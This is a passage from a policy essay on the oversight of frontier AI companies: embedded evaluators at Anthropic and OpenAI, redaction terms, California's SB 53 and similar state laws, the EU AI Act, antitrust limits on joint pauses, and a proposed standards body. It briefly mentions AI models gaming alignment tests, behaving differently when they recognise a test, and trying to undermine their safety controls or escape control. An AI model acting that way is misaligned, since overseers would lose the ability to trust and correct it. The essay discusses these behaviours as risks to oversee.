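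Cotra also explains why it is hard to agree on the harm. There is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but a model may have learned during training to do well on the tests without becoming safer. Two competent researchers can look at the same evidence about an AI model and disagree on whether the model is dangerous, whereas anyone who has to judge an image of child abuse can recognise it. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, writes that the American government is also less worried than the companies.

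Customers have some leverage over defects that affect their own work, such as those that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. But if a model helped someone make a biological weapon, most of the victims would not be the developer's customers, just as the fisheries downstream of Lenox's factory were not Lenox's customers. Insurers could act on the victims' behalf by inspecting developers and charging careless ones more, but they have no reason to do so for risks they don't cover. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from companies' policies.

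Foreign rivals make unilateral promises harder to keep. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that when DeepSeek released its V4 model in April 2026, the company estimated that the model was three to six months behind the frontier. DeepSeek had a reason to understate the gap. If the estimate was right, OpenAI's two-week halt in August used up 8% to 15% of such a lead, assuming that Chinese developers kept working at the same pace. A six-month pause could have used up all of it. Competition from China is therefore a good argument against a long pause by one company, but a poor argument against short delays, better security or outside inspection.

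Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test each other's models before release. Curi reports that some people thought this unlikely because the companies compete fiercely. This would be peer monitoring between companies that have strong reasons to learn each other's secrets.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Until recently, outside evaluators usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can cause harm while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. In addition, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Apollo, a British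 evaluator, hoped to be hired for embedded evaluation, but the Hugging Face case supports its argument.

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised to give a team of outsiders "employee-like access". On 15 October the company announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six evaluators have company equipment, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can make it remove information in predefined categories and decides what belongs in them. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and in October it was in early discussions with several other organisations, including Hugging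 Face.

METR published two reports three weeks later. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help other developers move faster. METR had kept the right to disclose the redactions and to say whether its findings depended on the redacted material.

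The other report, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. A study of published documents could hardly have found this, because METR relied on a private version of Anthropic's report and a large amount of unpublished data. The finding shows that an embedded evaluator can publicly question how a company applies its own rules, though not that the company will change its mind.

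Readers had to take more of METR's reasoning on trust than they did in the spring pilot with four companies. In that pilot, METR said that no redacted information had been important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report. The two exercises covered different subjects, so the comparison is imperfect. But evaluators with deeper access will probably see more evidence that a company wants to keep from its rivals, and so publish a smaller share of what they know.

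### OpenAI's four assessors

Sam Altman matched Amodei's promise on 12 September. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. Their agreements differ considerably.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months at OpenAI looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety controls. The team will publish two reports. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's account of the limits on what it can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.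 If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within the agreed access. Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks more like contract work than an independent assessment.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the clearest terms. From early December, Transluce's staff have six weeks to examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception and similar behaviour. They can use a handful of models, including at least one unreleased model, and read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, although OpenAI covers the computing costs. Transluce can't publish results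 about unreleased models, which is a serious restriction when the greatest concern is what happens before release. An unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Transluce can also take disputes to that committee.

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, said that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to other staff, that no standards yet existed for such work, and that it expected to deepen its relationships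 with the assessors over time.

OpenAI therefore delivered a real programme, but it fell short of what Altman had promised two months earlier. Mowshowitz points out that nobody forced the company to do even this much. He also notes that OpenAI presented the programme as fulfilling its White House commitment and didn't mention Altman's pledge. Outsiders could see the shortfall because "employee-like" is a fairly clear standard and two of the assessors had negotiated the right to describe their conditions.

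### Auditors in other industries

Anthropic compares METR's staff to bank examiners, government officials who work inside the largest banks. The comparison describes their access better than their powers. A bank has to admit its examiners, and their agency can order it to stop an unsafe practice. METR has no such authority. It can publish, however, while American bank examiners generally keep their reports on individual banks secret. Because METR depends on readers to put pressure on Anthropic, the redactions are more damaging than they would be for an examiner with legal powers.

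Nuclear regulation offers a closer model of employee-like access. American rules require reactor operators to give the NRC's resident inspectors the same immediate access as regular plant employees, and operators can't withdraw it after an unwelcome finding. Anthropic, by contrast, can revoke whatever authority it gives METR, according to *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Revoking it would embarrass Anthropic, which gives METR some protection, but that protection comes from Anthropic's reputation, which METR is also supposed to be checking.

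Gyges also argues that METR would fail the independence rules for accountants. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees. Curi reports that one of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face hack is married to Paul Christiano, who later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. A METR spokesperson said he joined after the investigation had ended. Defenders reply that the field is small and that people who have worked at AI companies are well placed to evaluate models.

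METR and Transluce are more independent than financial auditors in one respect. A company normally pays its auditor, who may lose the client after a critical report, whereas METR has said it takes no funding from frontier developers. But financial auditors work to detailed common standards, a public board inspects the firms that audit American listed companies, and investors can sue over a negligent audit. AI evaluators have little of this. Transluce will document its working conditions using a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should at least make assessments easier to compare.

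Cotra worries that talk of "auditing" is premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. That seems right about whether a model is safe, but an evaluator can still check simpler facts, such as whether monitoring covered every training run. OpenAI's monitoring did not cover every run before the hack.

Evaluations also need to lead to fixes. After comparing AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, the Belfer Center researchers recommended formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. None of the published terms of the AI arrangements obliges a company to fix the problems an evaluator finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that without mandatory fixes and clear responsibilities, evaluations could become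 "a checkbox exercise".

### Laws that enforce a company's own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, turned part of the voluntary system into law in January 2026. It applies in full to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models above a certain size. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that covers topics such as its thresholds for catastrophic risk, its safeguards and the security of its model weights. A developer that violates its framework, or makes a materially false statement about following it, faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can seek the penalty.

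California's SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, including their thresholds and methods, but makes them disclose evidence that could inform later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, calls this a way out of an "evidence dilemma", in which legislators who act early may fix bad rules in place and those who wait may leave people exposed to serious harm. Companies also have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and the law protects employees who raise concerns. This approach resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's "enforced self-regulation", except that California doesn't approve a framework before the company adopts it.

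New York and Illinois have followed California's approach. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). It has the same revenue threshold, also requires safety frameworks, and gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. A first violation can bring a penalty of up to $1 million. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect on the same date, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028 and could supply the regular checking that SB 53 lacks, if auditors examine decisions as well as documents.

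The EU's AI Act, by contrast, imposes binding duties, such as assessing and reducing systemic risks, on the makers of the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes such risks in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (Ansari 2026, *Beyond Training*). A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how companies can meet these duties. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show compliance in some other way, which makes the code a form of co-regulation. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

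The code sets stricter requirements for what a framework contains than SB 53 does. It names four risks that every signatory has to assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office but often don't have to publish more than a summary. Mistral, which has no framework on METR's public list, could therefore have one that only officials have seen.

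The possible fines also differ greatly. A $1 million penalty is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face California's full requirements. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, a power the Act set to begin in August 2026. For a company with $10 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $300 million. One Californian fine would matter little to a developer that stood to lose hundreds of millions by delaying a model, though the publicity and lawsuits citing the violation might matter more.

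### Will companies promise less?

SB 53 punishes companies for breaking their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to write vague or modest ones that are harder to violate. Platforms faced a similar incentive under the EU's disinformation code, and they cut their commitments by 31% just before audits began. SB 53 limits the problem by requiring every framework to cover certain topics, but a company can address a topic without promising much.

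SB 53 also requires a company to publish and justify any material change to its framework within 30 days. This could reduce the silent revisions that Zhu measured, though a company might justify a revision in general terms and still leave out individual changes.

Some companies have separated their voluntary public commitments from those the law can enforce. OpenAI has a *Frontier Governance Framework* as well as its broader Preparedness Framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its older safety policy as a voluntary document. This separation could be useful, since a company can try an ambitious precaution without risking a fine if it proves unworkable. It could also leave the most demanding promises as legally unenforceable as they were before.

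Anthropic dropped its unilateral promise to pause less than two months after SB 53 took effect. The timing fits the theory that legal enforcement makes companies promise less, but Anthropic gave competition as its reason, and the promise was in its voluntary policy. Researchers could test the theory better by comparing how legally required and voluntary documents change over several years. If enforcement makes companies promise less, the legally required documents should weaken faster.

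A minimum standard set by regulators would reduce developers' incentive to promise little, and the EU code's list of risks begins to do this. But minimum standards can become outdated. Ansari observes that a developer can make a model more capable by giving it more computing power each time someone uses it, and this computing power doesn't count towards the EU's training threshold.

### Antitrust limits on joint promises

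Many of the problems with unilateral promises would disappear if the leading companies made the same promise together, but American antitrust law makes some joint promises risky. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private plaintiffs who prove a violation can recover three times their losses.

Good intentions are not a complete defence under US antitrust law. An American engineering society forbade its members to discuss prices with a client before the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected this argument and held that competitors can't justify a restraint on competition by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. An agreement between AI companies to delay their best models would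 invite the same objection.

Other kinds of cooperation are much safer. Companies that tell each other about a security flaw or develop a common test that anyone can use still compete on products and prices. The risk increases when they agree on what each may sell and when, as they would in a joint pause.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Musk's AI business). They claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). The subscribers will probably need more evidence than public statements. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an actual agreement, because competitors often act alike without one. But even a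 weak lawsuit can lead lawyers to advise against the next joint meeting.

Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would probably be enough for shared tests and incident reports, but it would be less reassuring for a joint pause, because private plaintiffs can sue even when regulators don't object. Companies can also use antitrust as an excuse, since it doesn't stop a company from giving evaluators access, protecting staff who raise concerns or delaying its own model.

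### Pledges, law or a supervised standards body

People who would rely on voluntary pledges for now can argue that companies can change them quickly. OpenAI tightened its rules for models in training within weeks of the Hugging Face hack. Anthropic had evaluators in its offices about a month after promising them, which is faster than any legislature works. A White House official told Curi that companies have the most expertise. A detailed law written in 2023 would have focused on finished models and might have missed the risks during training that now worry evaluators most.

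However, companies can loosen a pledge as quickly as they can tighten it. Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, and OpenAI narrowed its promise of employee-like access. Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI told Curi that the companies' measures were good but rested "only" on goodwill, which he considered insufficient. A law can also require a company to have and follow a safety plan while leaving it free to update the methods, as SB 53 does. The speed of change is therefore a better argument against detailed technical rules than against law in general.

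People who trust only law and liability have good evidence that money and legal powers change behaviour. Breaking NIH's grant conditions had consequences that breaking scientists' norms did not, and Responsible Care's members did little about pollution when reducing it was expensive. Liability also doesn't require legislators to know the right precaution in advance, because a company that has to pay for the harm it causes has a reason to find the precaution itself and to protect people who aren't its customers.

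Liability works less well for the worst disasters. A company can't pay more than it owns, so it has too little reason to prevent damage many times greater than its assets. Victims may also be unable to prove which model helped an attacker. Regulators can act before harm occurs, but they need evidence that the companies hold, and Curi found a general consensus that Washington was unlikely to act soon. Law isn't always necessary, since platforms searched for child abuse images and DNA suppliers screened orders without being required to. But these measures cost less than a long pause in AI development would, so they don't justify relying on pledges that are expensive to keep.

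Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a combination of the two in July 2026. *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) describes a US-led standards body that would vet frontier models before release and could slow the industry if necessary. He based the idea on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that oversees American brokers. He wanted testing that was "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous" (quoted in Rubio-Licht).

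FINRA has several things that voluntary AI schemes lack. Federal law requires most brokerage firms dealing with the public to join. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel them, the kind of graduated penalties that Ayres and Braithwaite recommended. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, approves its rules and hears appeals. Such supervision can also reduce the antitrust problem. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed the exchange to fix brokers' commissions because Congress had given the SEC power over those rates. An AI standards body with similar legal backing could perhaps coordinate a delay that companies couldn't arrange among themselves without antitrust risk.

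FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, may be a poor model for frontier AI. It oversees more than 3,000 firms and can expel one without much effect on the others or on its own budget. An AI body might depend on four or five members for its money and expertise, so expelling one such as Google would be a much bigger decision. The AI body would also have no authority over foreign developers unless governments controlled access to the American market. FINRA has also missed serious misconduct. In 2009, a committee it set up found that its staff had missed chances to investigate Allen Stanford's multibillion-dollar investment fraud despite repeated warnings.

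The model is still the most promising of the three if the government makes membership compulsory and provides public supervision. It could produce technical rules faster than a legislature can, with better enforcement than a pledge provides. Without these conditions, it would have Responsible Care's weaknesses, although with fewer members and better-informed evaluators.

The companies have moved towards a standards body without government supervision. *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026) reported on 14 September that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were in talks, and that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had reportedly advised President Trump against the idea. OpenAI confirmed the work the next day (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). By 28 September the three companies, which had first wanted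 federal oversight, reportedly planned to create a "Standards Authority for Frontier AI" themselves (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). The Joint Commitment, signed a day later, asks each company to have an external auditor but does not create a common body.

Two proposals would give the evaluators more government backing. Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives that would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators. Supporting the bill is better evidence of OpenAI's goodwill than signing the letter about DNA screening, because the bill would bind OpenAI itself, though it would also bind its rivals. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.
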